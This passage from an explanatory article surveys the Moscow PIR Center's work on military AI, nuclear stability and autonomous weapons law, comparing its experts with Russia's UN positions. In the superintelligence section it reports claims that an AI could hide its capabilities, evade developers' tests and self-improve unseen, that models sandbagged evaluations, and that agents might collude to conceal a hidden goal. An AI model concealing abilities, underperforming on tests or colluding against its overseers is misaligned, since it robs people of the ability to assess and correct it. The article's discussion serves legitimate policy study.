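# The PIR Center and its work on artificial intelligence and international security

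## What is the PIR Center, and how did it come to study AI?

The PIR Center is a non-governmental think tank in Moscow that works on nuclear nonproliferation, arms control and international security. Vladimir Orlov, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation and Russian foreign policy, founded it in April 1994 and directs it today. PIR stands for the Russian words for "policy studies in Russia" and also spells the Russian word for "feast". Most of the Center's work concerns nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence is a sideline that two people have largely sustained since the late 2010s.

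The Center's main project was at first a journal, *Yaderny Kontrol* ("Nuclear Control"). Orlov launched it in 1994, and the first issue is dated January 1995. According to the PIR Center biography *Orlov, Vladimir A*, it was the first Russian journal on nonproliferation. In 2007 it became *Security Index*, with Russian and English editions. The journal ended in 2016, but the Center still uses the title for a series of occasional papers and, since 2024, for a yearbook it produces with MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university.

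The PIR Center's core research program, Nuclear Nonproliferation & Russia, follows the review conferences of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), arms control, and Iran's nuclear program. A second program, Global & Regional Security: New Ideas for Russia, looks for ideas that Russian foreign and defense policy could use. It covers European security, the BRICS group of states, and new technologies and AI.

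### Standing and official ties

In 2010 the Center gained consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). Several thousand non-governmental organizations hold this status, which lets them send representatives to the Council's public meetings and, depending on their category, submit written statements or ask to speak. It gives them no vote and does not mean that the UN endorses their views. In 2020 Russia's Ministry of Economic Development added the Center to its register of socially oriented non-profit organizations. Russian law makes organizations in this category eligible for state support.

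The PIR Center describes its purpose as strengthening the place of Russian experts in the world and "defending Russia's national interests at the international level". The grantmakers' network EDGE Funders carries an undated and apparently older description, in which the first objective is to promote democracy and the rule of law in Russia. Another is to analyze security issues independently, though "from a Russian perspective". Both descriptions take a national viewpoint, but the current one no longer includes the domestic political aim.

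Orlov has worked with the United Nations and the Russian state as well as the Center. He was a UN consultant on disarmament education in 2001–2002 and sat on the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters from 2015 to 2018. He took part in five NPT review conferences between 1995 and 2022, at times as a counsellor to the Russian delegation. According to the World Economic Forum's *Vladimir Orlov*, he stepped down as the Center's chief executive in April 2015 but stayed on its board. He also headed a research center at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. Albert Zulkharneev was the PIR Center's director at its 25th anniversary in 2019, and Orlov has since returned to the post.

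The Center's closest institutional tie is with MGIMO. Orlov has been a professor there since 2017, and in 2024 he founded a master's program in international security that the Center and the university run together. The Center's staff also teach a course at MGIMO on new technologies and international security. Officials also come to the Center's events. In July 2026, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov and Andrey Belousov, who led the Russian delegation to that year's NPT review conference, spoke at its summer school.

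In late April 2014 the foreign minister, the defense minister and the head of the presidential administration all sent the PIR Center congratulations on its twentieth anniversary. Despite these ties, the Justice Ministry put it on the list of "foreign agents" on 3 September.

### Funding

The Justice Ministry listed the PIR Center as a foreign agent because it received money from abroad. A 2012 law required organizations to register as foreign agents if they received foreign funding and engaged in "political activity", and a 2014 amendment let the ministry list them without their consent. The Moscow Times' *Justice Ministry Adds Nuclear Research Center to 'Foreign Agents' List* reported that critics say the term suggests espionage and scares off partners.

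American foundations had supported the Center since its second year. MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Policy Studies in Russia* lists eight grants between 1995 and 2012, totaling $3,364,216. The early ones were small and went mainly to the journal. From 2001 each was worth at least $600,000, and together they averaged roughly $240,000 a year until the last one ended. That last grant paid for staff salaries and office space as well as research and courses.

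The Center left the foreign-agents register on 24 February 2016, according to *Scientific Center of International Studies "PIR"*, an entry in a database maintained by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group. *Government Against Rights Groups*, an August 2016 chronicle of the law's effects, reports that twelve organizations had been removed from the register by then because the ministry had acknowledged that they no longer took foreign money.

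Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for Policy Studies in Russia* lists eight grants from 2004 on, without giving the amounts. Carnegie made two of them after the Center was removed from the ministry's register, in December 2016 and December 2018. Each was for 24 months, to support talks between Russian and American experts on nuclear security. The list does not specify which legal entity received the money, so it does not prove that the organization that had been on the register went back to foreign funding. The last grant would have run out around the end of 2020. On this evidence, the American money stopped more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and so not because of it.

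The Center already received Russian public money before the war. PIR Center's *Presidential Grants Foundation Launched An Assessment Of Projects Realization* (2021) links the 2020 summer school to the Presidential Grants Foundation, which distributes state funds to non-profit groups. PIR Center (2023) announced that the same foundation was supporting an educational project on nonproliferation and arms control from August to December 2023. That October, a second state-backed funder, the Gorchakov Public Diplomacy Fund, gave a grant for the next school, according to PIR Center's *The XXIII International School on Global Security received grant support* (2023). Neither announcement gives the size of the grant, so it is unclear how much of the Center's budget these funders covered or whether they made up for the money Americans used to give.

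### From information threats to AI

The PIR Center worked on information security and drones before it turned to AI. Its AI work belongs to a project called *International Information Security, Cyber Threats, and Impact of Emerging Technologies*. In the project's description, the Center's staff write that their authors were among the first in Russia to describe new technologies that could affect international security. The earliest work they list is *Information Challenges to National and International Security*, a 2001 monograph edited by A. V. Fedorov and V. N. Tsygichko. General Evstafiev's 2005 book on unmanned aerial vehicles covered their history, their uses and the danger that they would spread. In 2016, Oleg Demidov published a book on internet governance, and Orlov spoke at Davos about the vulnerability of nuclear infrastructure to cyberattack.

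Judging by their titles and subjects, none of these was about AI. The first entry that mentions it is from 2018, when the Center's publications distinguished three groups of threats from military AI. The list is decent evidence of an early interest in drones and cyber threats. It shows work on AI starting in 2018, which is fairly early but not far ahead of others.

Vadim Kozyulin, who did most of this work, covers the period between the drone book and 2018 in *PIR-25*, an essay for the PIR Center's 25th anniversary. He recalls that autonomous robots, AI and hypersonic vehicles had begun to change the field "a few years ago" and that the new technologies program grew out of this. He names a 2016 conference, Agenda 21 – New Technologies and Global Security Challenges, as an early step. Later studies covered lethal autonomous systems and AI in military communications, intelligence, missile early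 warning and the control of nuclear weapons. Kozyulin was a participant writing for a celebration, and the claim that the Center was "one of the first" to notice the change is his own.

The program has gone by several names. Kozyulin signed the essay as project director for New Technologies and International Security, while *Vadim Kozyulin*, a short entry by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists him as director of an Emerging Technologies and Global Security Project. According to both, he also ran the Center's project on Asian security, so AI was only part of one person's job.

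The project in its latest form has five topics:

- AI and international security in general
- cooperation between states on regulating AI
- the use of AI in diplomacy, public administration and international organizations
- international regulation of lethal autonomous systems
- the law of armed conflict under new technological conditions

The staff hoped to help draft international law on lethal autonomous systems, hold conferences on military AI, publish a series on the risks of new technologies, and train young experts.

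The project is probably no longer running as a research project. The PIR Center's website now appears to group it with archived programs, and the center's *Active Projects 2025-2026* (2025) lists eight projects, none of them a research project on AI. The closest are two projects on Russia's cooperation with Africa and with the Gulf states, which cover "high technologies" as well as security, and a training project on open-source intelligence about nuclear proliferation.

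The PIR Center's work on AI has shifted to teaching instead. Of the four plans, it has recently made the most progress on training young experts. In December 2025, it reported a seminar with MGIMO on AI and international security (PIR Center, 2025), and it held another on military AI on 2 April 2026 (PIR Center, 2026). AI was also a central topic of the summer school it ran with MGIMO in June and July 2026 under Priority 2030, a state program that supports universities (PIR Center, 2026).

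### Vadim Kozyulin and Yulia Tseshkovskaya

Kozyulin came to AI from work on the arms trade. He graduated from MGIMO in 1990, worked in the Soviet and then Russian Foreign Ministry and at the newspaper *Moscow News*, and joined the Center in 1994, the year it opened. From 2000 to 2002 he studied the management of "military-technical cooperation", the Russian term for arms sales and related work with foreign states. According to PIR Center's *Kozyulin, Vadim B*, he has more than 300 publications, on subjects including illicit arms trafficking, Central Asia, Russia's relations with NATO and military AI. He sits on an expert council on the law of armed conflict at the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament.

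Kozyulin left the Center's staff in 2021 and has been a consultant since, while keeping a seat on its Executive Board. His main post is now chief researcher at the Diplomatic Academy. The Academy used to be a separate institution of the Foreign Ministry but is now part of MGIMO. It calls itself the Diplomatic Academy of MGIMO, and the Academy's *Sergey V. Shitkov* describes its director as a first vice-rector of the university. Kozyulin therefore works for the Center's main teaching partner, which the Foreign Ministry backs. This connection is relevant to his writing on Russian policy, though it doesn't show whether he agrees with that policy.

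Tseshkovskaya, by contrast, took a master's degree in international relations at MGIMO and worked at the Center from 2017 to 2020 as assistant to the founder, project coordinator and consultant. Since 2021 she has worked on new technology in logistics. She heads marketing at Evocargo, a Moscow company that develops driverless cargo trucks, and gives guest lectures on autonomous systems and AI in international relations. According to PIR Center's *Tseshkovskaya, Yulia V*, she has been on the Center's Advisory Board since 2024. Her job gives her direct knowledge of the civilian autonomy business, but it is in marketing, and her degree is not in engineering.

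Neither of them is still on the Center's regular staff. Their articles and lectures are best read as their own views, except where the Center adopts a position in its own name.

### Terms their work relies on

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States dispute the exact definition, because autonomy in real weapons is a matter of degree. A pilot who picks out an aircraft and fires a missile at it has chosen the target. A drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the source, leaves more of that choice to the machine.

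The main forum for the subject is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed LAWS since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all of them. They take decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

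Much of the argument there is about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The dispute is over whether a machine can apply these rules, especially proportionality, which requires judging a particular situation and not just recognizing an object.

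Strategic stability is a concept from the older nuclear debate in which the Center developed. It means a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first, and analysts usually divide it into two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side sees a gain in striking first, even in an acute crisis. It weakens if a government comes to believe that it must launch its missiles at once or lose them. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a reason to build up its weapons rapidly. It weakens if one side develops something, such as a missile defense, that might deprive the other of its ability to retaliate, because the other can restore that ability by building more weapons. The two do not always go together, since a country that adds many well-hidden missiles makes a first strike against itself less attractive but may still set off an arms race.

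## How do its authors think AI could upset strategic stability?

In the autumn of 2018 Kozyulin wrote an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, another Moscow think tank, in which he sorted the threats from military AI into three groups. He developed the scheme in a 2019 PIR Center paper, *Искусственный интеллект в военной сфере* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Military Sphere"), and kept it in the slides for his April 2026 lecture, *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military Artificial Intelligence"). The groups are:

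- loss of meaningful human control over the use of force
- damage to strategic stability
- outsourcing of command and intelligence, his term for handing command, communications, intelligence and surveillance work to AI

He wrote that by 2019 the public had noticed only one of these, human control over weapons. Diplomats were already discussing it under the CCW. The other two are closer to the PIR Center's usual subject, nuclear deterrence. He argues for them through two chains of cause and effect, one about submarines and one about the time a leader has to decide.

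### Submarines in a transparent ocean

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to hit back after an attack, known as a second strike. Missile submarines protect that ability best because they are harder to find than airfields or silos. In his 2019 paper, Kozyulin argued that autonomous weapons could weaken this protection by making the oceans "more transparent" and eventually detecting and following the submarines. An enemy could then sink them at the start of a war, so their owner could no longer be sure of retaliating. Kozyulin doesn't go further, but that doubt would weaken both crisis stability and arms-race stability.

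Kozyulin describes the hardware in his lecture. Sea Hunter, an American unmanned ship for hunting submarines, costs a tenth as much to build as a crewed ship and a fortieth as much to run. He says it has a range of 19,000 km and a speed of 27 knots, and can spend 90 days at sea in groups of 10 to 15. He also describes Boeing's Orca, an underwater robot of about 50 tonnes, and Israel's smaller BlueWhale. The US Navy has ordered five Orcas, and the German navy has tested the BlueWhale.

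With vessels this cheap, a navy could plausibly watch far more of the sea, but it is less clear that it could keep track of a submarine. To make its range last 90 days, Sea Hunter would have to average less than 5 knots, and at 27 knots it would use up that range in about 16 days. A nuclear submarine has no such fuel problem. Orca has to surface and run its diesel generators when its batteries are low, and BlueWhale makes only 7 knots under water. Finding the submarine is harder still, and Kozyulin gives no figure for how far away any of these vessels could detect a quiet one.

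Researchers at SIPRI see the same danger but think it is further off. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), they argue that autonomy in conventional weapons could threaten second-strike forces and so push a government to act first in a crisis. But they expect key parts of technologically advanced states' second-strike forces to survive in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy many hardened and scattered targets. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, are more exposed.

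A more worried view comes from a 2024 report by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the report warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors threaten America's own missile submarines. Its author used the threat to argue for a new mobile land-based missile, so the report is hardly neutral.

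Kozyulin's chain is therefore a reasonable long-term worry, but it describes the present poorly. It also leaves out land-based nuclear forces, where there is more evidence. Su and colleagues cite Chinese research according to which China and Russia fear that the United States will learn to track their mobile missile launchers. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar.

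### Decisions at machine speed

Kozyulin expects AI to take over military decisions by degrees. In 2019 he set out roughly these steps:

1. AI collects and analyzes information and prepares it for a person, who decides.
2. Military events speed up, which leaves less time to assess them.
3. AI drafts possible courses of action, and the person picks one.
4. The person becomes the slowest part of the process, "a hindrance, a brake".
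5. The decision itself passes to the machine, and in the end this may include strategic decisions.

In the 2018 article he called the shortage of time "strategic time pressure". He imagined there that people would still approve the machine's choice, but with "just one button to press".

Kozyulin has good evidence for the early steps. Project Maven, one of the Pentagon's main AI programs, analyzes drone video and satellite images. According to Kozyulin, analysts used to spend 80% of their working time just looking at pictures, and the volume of information that Maven passed to American commanders grew tenfold in 2024, to a petabyte. Another Pentagon program, COMPASS, infers an opponent's intentions and suggests probing moves to test them. The Pentagon also plans to experiment with battle management using AI agents, which can carry out multi-stage tasks without constant supervision. Kozyulin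 compares this with the stock market, where trading programs get an order confirmed in about 3 milliseconds and some need no human approval.

The last step, in which AI makes strategic decisions, has much less support. Kozyulin wrote in 2019 that no soldier or politician would admit that AI makes such decisions, and that the world knew only "weak" AI. He expected that "strong" AI and later super-AI would "presumably" take them on, but the only reason he gave for a government to accept this was the need for speed. As a sign of the change, he cited only that someone in the United States had recently raised the idea of an automatic system for using nuclear weapons. He compared it to Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, which Soviet engineers designed to get launch orders through even if an attack had killed the leadership. The American system was only a proposal, and the one that exists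 is Russian, which is awkward for an argument based mostly on American technology.

Some governments have since promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must never supplant human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, as the retired American general Shanahan (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. By SIPRI's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over these decisions. Nuclear forces may also be slow to adopt AI, partly because its output is unreliable, according to SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But Su and colleagues warn that the pressure to operate at machine speed, which Kozyulin also describes, could weaken the promises.

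SIPRI's researchers argue that AI raises the risk of nuclear escalation more by making it harder for people to exercise judgment than by removing them from decisions. People tend to accept a machine's output without questioning it (automation bias), and they can't question it much if the system is opaque or time is short. In a 2024 study of fictional nuclear crises, language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did. The danger is greatest for countries that keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, as Russia and the United States do. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received such a warning, judged it to be false and didn't report it. An officer in his position who trusted the machine could do great harm while still formally making the decision. Kozyulin's image of the single button describes this danger better than his later prediction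 that the machine will decide alone.

Time pressure also has causes other than AI. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister spoke of having 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The missile had AI-based guidance, but its speed and the short distance are enough to explain most of the time pressure. Kozyulin's chain leaves out the possibility that AI could give leaders more time by processing data faster and detecting an attack sooner.

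By April 2026 he was putting his case more strongly. According to PIR Center's *Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he told the seminar that humans now carry out commands issued by AI. The nearest example on his slides is Lavender, an Israeli program that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A score is still a recommendation, though a commander in a hurry may treat it as an order. The conclusions on the slides are milder: people have a shrinking role on the battlefield, AI still hallucinates and its conclusions are hard to explain, and keeping human control over it is important.

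### The "technological dictate"

Both chains rest on an idea that Kozyulin called "technological dictate" in 2019: once a technology appears, states have to build it into their weapons. A country that falls behind may never catch up, so none feels able to stop. The leaders of the race hope for the kind of advantage the United States had in 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Kozyulin thinks they are very unlikely to get it, because even a weak opponent can now do enormous damage, for example through cyber operations, and a country that is behind will look for the most destructive means available. The race therefore leaves everyone less safe, and it uses money that could have gone to reducing poverty or protecting the environment.

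This is the best-argued part of the 2019 paper, but it is about why arms races aren't worthwhile and doesn't establish that technology leaves states no choice. In the lecture, Kozyulin makes that case with a history of "technological predetermination", matching inventions with the military strategies that followed them. His main example is 1914, when Europe's general staffs had railways, the telegraph, conscription and mobilization plans. He presents this combination as a mechanism for sliding into the First World War.

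In the familiar version of this argument, railways let armies move millions of conscripts to the front on a fixed timetable. Whoever mobilized first would have an advantage, and generals could not easily halt a mobilization halfway, so each government felt it had to act before diplomacy was finished. With AI, the argument goes, the speed of machines would again set the pace, but in minutes rather than days.

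The comparison explains time pressure well, but historians still argue over how far the timetables dictated leaders' decisions. Kozyulin's own examples are mixed. He pairs tanks with the ideas of Britain's John Fuller and Germany's Heinz Guderian, yet Britain largely ignored Fuller. His 2019 paper ends with a case in which politics restrained technology. In 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear tests, and in 1963 a treaty banned them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kozyulin wanted a leader to do something similar for military AI, though he saw no forum able to stop the race and thought the United States unlikely to take the lead.

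His evidence that a new race has begun comes largely from American budgets. In his slides, US spending on military research and development rises from $63.3 billion in 2010 to $145.0 billion in 2024, or from 9.2% to 16.6% of the military budget. The shift is real but smaller than it looks. The figures appear to be in current dollars, and American consumer prices rose by roughly 44% over the period, so spending rose by about 60% after inflation, compared with 129% before. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also swelled the rest of the budget in 2010, which lowered research's share.

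A bigger problem is that these totals cover all military research, and Kozyulin doesn't estimate how much went to AI. The largest sum he gives for Project Maven is $13 billion over several years, less than a tenth of the research total for 2024 alone. Many of his other examples, such as hypersonic weapons, lasers and interceptors in space, would worry a nuclear planner even without AI.

Most of the examples are also American, though some are Chinese, European or Israeli. One slide describes Russia's National Defense Control Center in Moscow, which he says can store 236 petabytes of data, compared with 12 for its Pentagon counterpart. But showing that there is a race requires evidence from more than one country, and he has no usable figures for Russian or Chinese military research. His Russian figure, taken from a report to the UN, is €10 million for 2016, which is far too low to be the true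 total. In 2019 he portrayed Russia as a reluctant participant that was cutting its military budget. The war in Ukraine has since driven that budget up steeply.

The 2026 conclusions on strategic stability cover only the arms race and space, not incentives to strike first in a crisis. There, Kozyulin also lists technologies that could bring military dominance or "strategic invulnerability". This seems to conflict with his earlier view that no amount of superiority can make a state secure, unless he means that governments will pursue superiority anyway.

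### AI as a stabilizing influence

Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Moscow institute IMEMO and a member of the PIR Center's Advisory Board, argues that AI can stabilize as well as destabilize, while Kozyulin's chains include no stabilizing effects. In *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, which he wrote for the Center's 2026–2027 yearbook, he says that AI can strengthen nuclear command and communications, so that an attacker has to expect retaliation, and make early-warning systems more reliable. But it can also help an attacker find missiles and disable them before launch, and help missile defenses tell warheads from decoys.

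Stefanovich thinks the destabilizing effects are more likely to prevail unless the major powers communicate properly. He gives little argument for this, but one plausible reason is that a government can see that its rival has better sensors without knowing whether they are for warning or for attack. He is also more cautious than Kozyulin about claiming that one step leads to the next. Countries have attacked strategic targets in Europe and the Middle East with conventional weapons, but he observes that the use of force has so far stayed "somewhat measured and gradual".

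### General AI and superintelligence

Tseshkovskaya's main concern is the loss of control over AI. In July 2025 she wrote about "algorithmic war", which a summary in PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol* (2025) describes as war in which algorithms increasingly make the key battlefield decisions. According to PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025), at the seminar with MGIMO late that year she distinguished between narrow AI, which does specialized tasks, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities, and superintelligence, which might surpass humanity as a whole.

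Her most dramatic claim was that the transition to general AI could happen in secret. A system that realized it had surpassed human intelligence might hide the fact and then improve itself repeatedly, faster than people could follow. By the time anyone noticed, it might be too late to intervene. She did not explain how this would happen. The system would need a reason to hide, and it would have to get past its developers' tests and use their computers unnoticed. Concealment itself is plausible, since the safety laboratory Apollo Research found in 2024 that some models deliberately did badly on tests when doing well would have led to the loss of their abilities.

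Tseshkovskaya had better grounds for calling alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values, unsolved. She pointed out that people can't see how AI reaches its decisions, and that a system may develop intermediate goals that conflict with human values. In April 2026 she added that putting all human values into a form a machine can use is extremely difficult, and that more intelligent and independent systems are better at getting around restrictions. She divided safety work into stating goals correctly, making systems withstand errors and interference, and ensuring that people can oversee them and step in.

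She sorted expert opinion into three schools: "doomers", who warn of catastrophe, centrists, who want controlled development, and optimists, who think the fears are overstated. Her own account of a hidden transition is close to the doomers' view, as was her answer to a student who asked whether several AI agents could keep one another in check. She cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who thinks they could not. If one agent had a hidden goal, people might miss it, but the other agents might notice it and cooperate.

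Another student raised the concern that terrorists could use publicly available models to make chemical or biological weapons. Tseshkovskaya agreed that easier access makes abuse more likely and said that international bodies were working on proposals to restrict specialized biological models. She thought the main obstacle was that large technology companies don't want strict regulation.

Asked whether AI could replace military officers, she said that complete replacement was unlikely in the coming decades. She explained that Russia is still working on basic technology and computing capacity, so high-level AI command systems are a longer-term prospect there. Her forecast is more cautious than Kozyulin's, though he gives no date for when the machine takes over. It is also hard to reconcile with her own warning that general AI could arrive unnoticed and improve itself faster than people can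 follow, since nobody could then be confident that replacing officers would take decades.

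## What do its authors argue about autonomous weapons, and how close is that to Russia's position at the UN?

The PIR Center's authors who write about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) oppose a ban, as Russia does, and for much the same reasons. Their positions differ slightly, mainly because Kozyulin leaves open whether states need new international law, while Russia says they don't.

### Would a ban work?

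Kozyulin told a seminar on 24 March 2022 that prohibiting or restricting the development of LAWS did not seem feasible (PIR Center, 2022). He made this case again in his April 2026 lecture, and his slides list the obstacles: states don't trust each other, nobody could verify a ban, radio links are limited, and armies use electronic warfare.

He doesn't develop these points, but verification is probably the hardest. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. The radio problems explain why armies want autonomy, because a drone is useless once an enemy jams its link unless it can finish the attack alone.

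Some states would probably cheat, but a treaty could still be useful. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, and states agreed to it in 1995. The comparison is imperfect, because armies needed blinding lasers less than they now need drones that can survive jamming.

Kozyulin also thinks it is hard to define what a ban would cover. His slides show Russian weapons already in service, including the S-400 air defense system, the Kalibr cruise missile and a homing torpedo. All of them perform some functions without an operator, so a broad definition might include them.

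This is a problem for a total ban, but some advocates of new rules want something narrower. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't predict. It would restrict the others by type of target, place and duration. Commenting on the 2022 seminar, Tseshkovskaya argued that nobody can stop the technology any longer. She said states should discuss rules for using LAWS instead of a ban, but didn't say what the rules should be.

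### Could machines obey the law better than people?

Kozyulin also argues that LAWS can comply with IHL no worse than people do, and perhaps better. In 2022 he said that all recorded violations in recent decades had involved "weapons of the 20th century". His slides give the war in Nagorno-Karabakh as an example. One lists the weapons that hit civilian sites, according to human rights groups and others: heavy artillery, Grad and Smerch rockets, cluster munitions, aerial bombs and Scud missiles. Another lists drones used in the war, such as the Bayraktar TB2 and the Harop, and none of them are on the first list.

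This is weak evidence about autonomy, because a crew on the ground flies the TB2 and decides when it fires. Any credit for its record belongs to precise weapons and their operators. The record of drones has since become much worse. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in Ukraine in 2025, 120% more casualties than in 2024. Russian operators deliberately steered some of these drones at civilians. Kozyulin could reply that a machine has no such malice, but the person who gives it its targets might, and precision would then increase the harm.

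His slides also break each rule of IHL into computing tasks. For distinction, the machine needs a library of images and the ability to recognize patterns. For precaution, it has to estimate the risk to civilians and have information about their needs. For proportionality, it needs computing power and "the ability to assess military advantage", an ability critics doubt a machine can have.

Another of his slides describes how people set Lavender, the Israeli targeting program, to accept the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians for one Hamas fighter. A computer can apply such a ratio perfectly, but that doesn't make the ratio lawful. At the 2026 seminar, Tseshkovskaya raised the simpler problem that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one.

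Kozyulin quotes a 2019 paper for the GGE in which Russia made the same argument as he does. Russia claimed that LAWS could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by "moral" and religious attitudes. Human Rights Watch takes the opposite view of morality in its 2018 report *Heed the Call*, treating compassion as a check on killing that machines lack. Both sides have a point, since soldiers commit atrocities out of anger and also refuse unlawful orders out of conscience. The argument isn't unique to Russia, as Kozyulin also quotes a 2018 American paper, according to which new technology would lower the risk to civilians.

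### Human control and human dignity

Kozyulin told the 2026 seminar that AI is "merely a tool" and that only people can be held responsible for killing, according to the PIR Center. His slides add that human control may be indirect and that each state should choose what form that control takes. For example, a commander could exercise indirect control by limiting in advance where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which targets.

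Human Rights Watch objects that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful attack that no one intended or foresaw. Kozyulin's rule makes someone responsible, but it doesn't solve this problem, because convicting a commander of a war crime usually requires showing what he knew or intended.

Kozyulin also wants operators to be able to stop a mission in an emergency. This is hard to reconcile with his argument about radio links, since an operator can't stop a drone that is out of contact. Engineers could program the drone to abort its mission whenever it loses the link, but then it would be no better under jamming than an ordinary drone.

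He now puts less emphasis on human dignity than in 2022, when he called it the real reason the international community should consider limiting LAWS. The usual argument is that a machine can't understand what a human life is, so it shouldn't decide to end one, even in a lawful attack. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, so he could believe both that LAWS might obey the law and that states should consider limits. In his 2026 conclusions, he writes instead that ethical norms, human rights and human dignity "are taken into account, but not discussed". He may only be describing the state of the talks, but his conclusions no longer include the one argument he had offered for limits.

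### A former negotiator's account

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter in the Center's yearbook, is the most detailed text. The yearbook's contents page lists Andrey Malov as the chapter's author. According to PIR Center's *Malov, Andrey Yu*, he worked at the Foreign Ministry from 1993 to 2018 and led Russia's delegations on LAWS at the CCW from 2013 to 2018. He then joined the Center's Advisory Board and now works at MGIMO.

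Malov often reports Russia's position without comment, including its definition of LAWS and its view that limits on a weapon's tasks, duration and area can count as human control. But on several points he explicitly agrees with Russia. He writes that it is "hard not to agree" that existing law needs no adapting, and he finds no strong case for new prohibitions. He calls states that want a ban "radical" and regards "meaningful human control" as a political idea that each state could interpret to suit itself.

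Malov also rejects a ban based on the Martens Clause, a 19th-century principle that people remain under the protection of humanity and the public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. Human Rights Watch relies on this clause, but Malov argues that it isn't enough on its own to justify banning a weapon. He reports Russia's view that the clause applies to people's conduct and not to machines. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a person who hands the decision to a machine violates the clause.

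Malov's argument is weakest on Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. He concedes that these reviews have no common standard or international oversight, and that the vast majority of states have no procedure for them. He still thinks a mandatory mechanism for LAWS would be redundant. If most states don't carry out the reviews, existing law protects civilians less than he suggests.

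Malov departs a little from simply defending the status quo. He complains that the talks lack a goal and suggests that they could produce a set of best practices or recommendations.

### Side by side with Russia

Russia's most recent full statement is a working paper on military AI that it submitted to the UN in June 2026. It builds on Russia's contribution to A/80/78, the Secretary-General's report on the same subject. The table compares the two experts' views with this paper and with the 2023 paper from which Malov takes Russia's definition.

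| Question | Kozyulin (2026) | Malov (2024) | Russia (2023 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are LAWS? | Hard to define; armed drones that loiter are "precursors" | Reports Russia's definition | Unmanned systems, other than munitions, that work without any operator |
| Is new law necessary? | States should find out | No, but perhaps best practices | Talk of bans is premature; recommendations are acceptable |
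| What is human control? | Possibly indirect, but operators must be able to stop a mission | Possibly indirect; states choose the form | Possibly indirect; the ability to stop is one option among several |
| Do ethics and dignity matter? | Taken into account but not discussed | Not enough for a ban | Inappropriate to discuss |
| Where should states talk? | CCW | CCW | For LAWS, the GGE under a new mandate |

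Russia's definition is so narrow that a treaty based on it would apply to almost nothing that armies have today. It excludes any weapon in which an operator plays a part. It would also exclude the Harop, even if the Harop chose its own target, because it destroys itself when it hits the target and is therefore a munition. In his slides, Kozyulin treats the Harop as part of the problem. The Red Cross's definition covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, including some already in use.

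The two also differ on explainability. Kozyulin counts the difficulty of explaining AI's conclusions among its dangerous flaws, while Russia doesn't want to discuss explainability at all because it considers it a subjective, non-legal concept. Russia says the same of "reliability", though a few pages later it recommends making systems more reliable as a form of human control.

Kozyulin still uses the phrase "meaningful human control" as a heading, and he describes the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in neutral terms. Russia calls the summits "destructive" because a limited group of countries sets their agenda.

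None of this proves that either side has influenced the other. Besides Malov, the two are linked by Andrey Belousov, who headed the Foreign Ministry division that dealt with the CCW from 2014 to 2019 and joined the Center's Advisory Board in 2024, according to PIR Center's *Belousov, Andrey I*. Kozyulin's change of view on dignity brought him closer to Russia's position, but he gives no reason for it. There is even less evidence that the Center influenced Russia. Russia's 2026 paper cites UN documents and no think tank. It accepts recommendations, as Malov had proposed, but this need not reflect his influence, since the GGE had already adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019.

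Russian experts don't all follow the official line either. In April 2026, the month of Kozyulin's lecture, Begishev proposed a complete ban on autonomous weapons that people don't meaningfully control (*United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use*, 2026).

### The votes in New York

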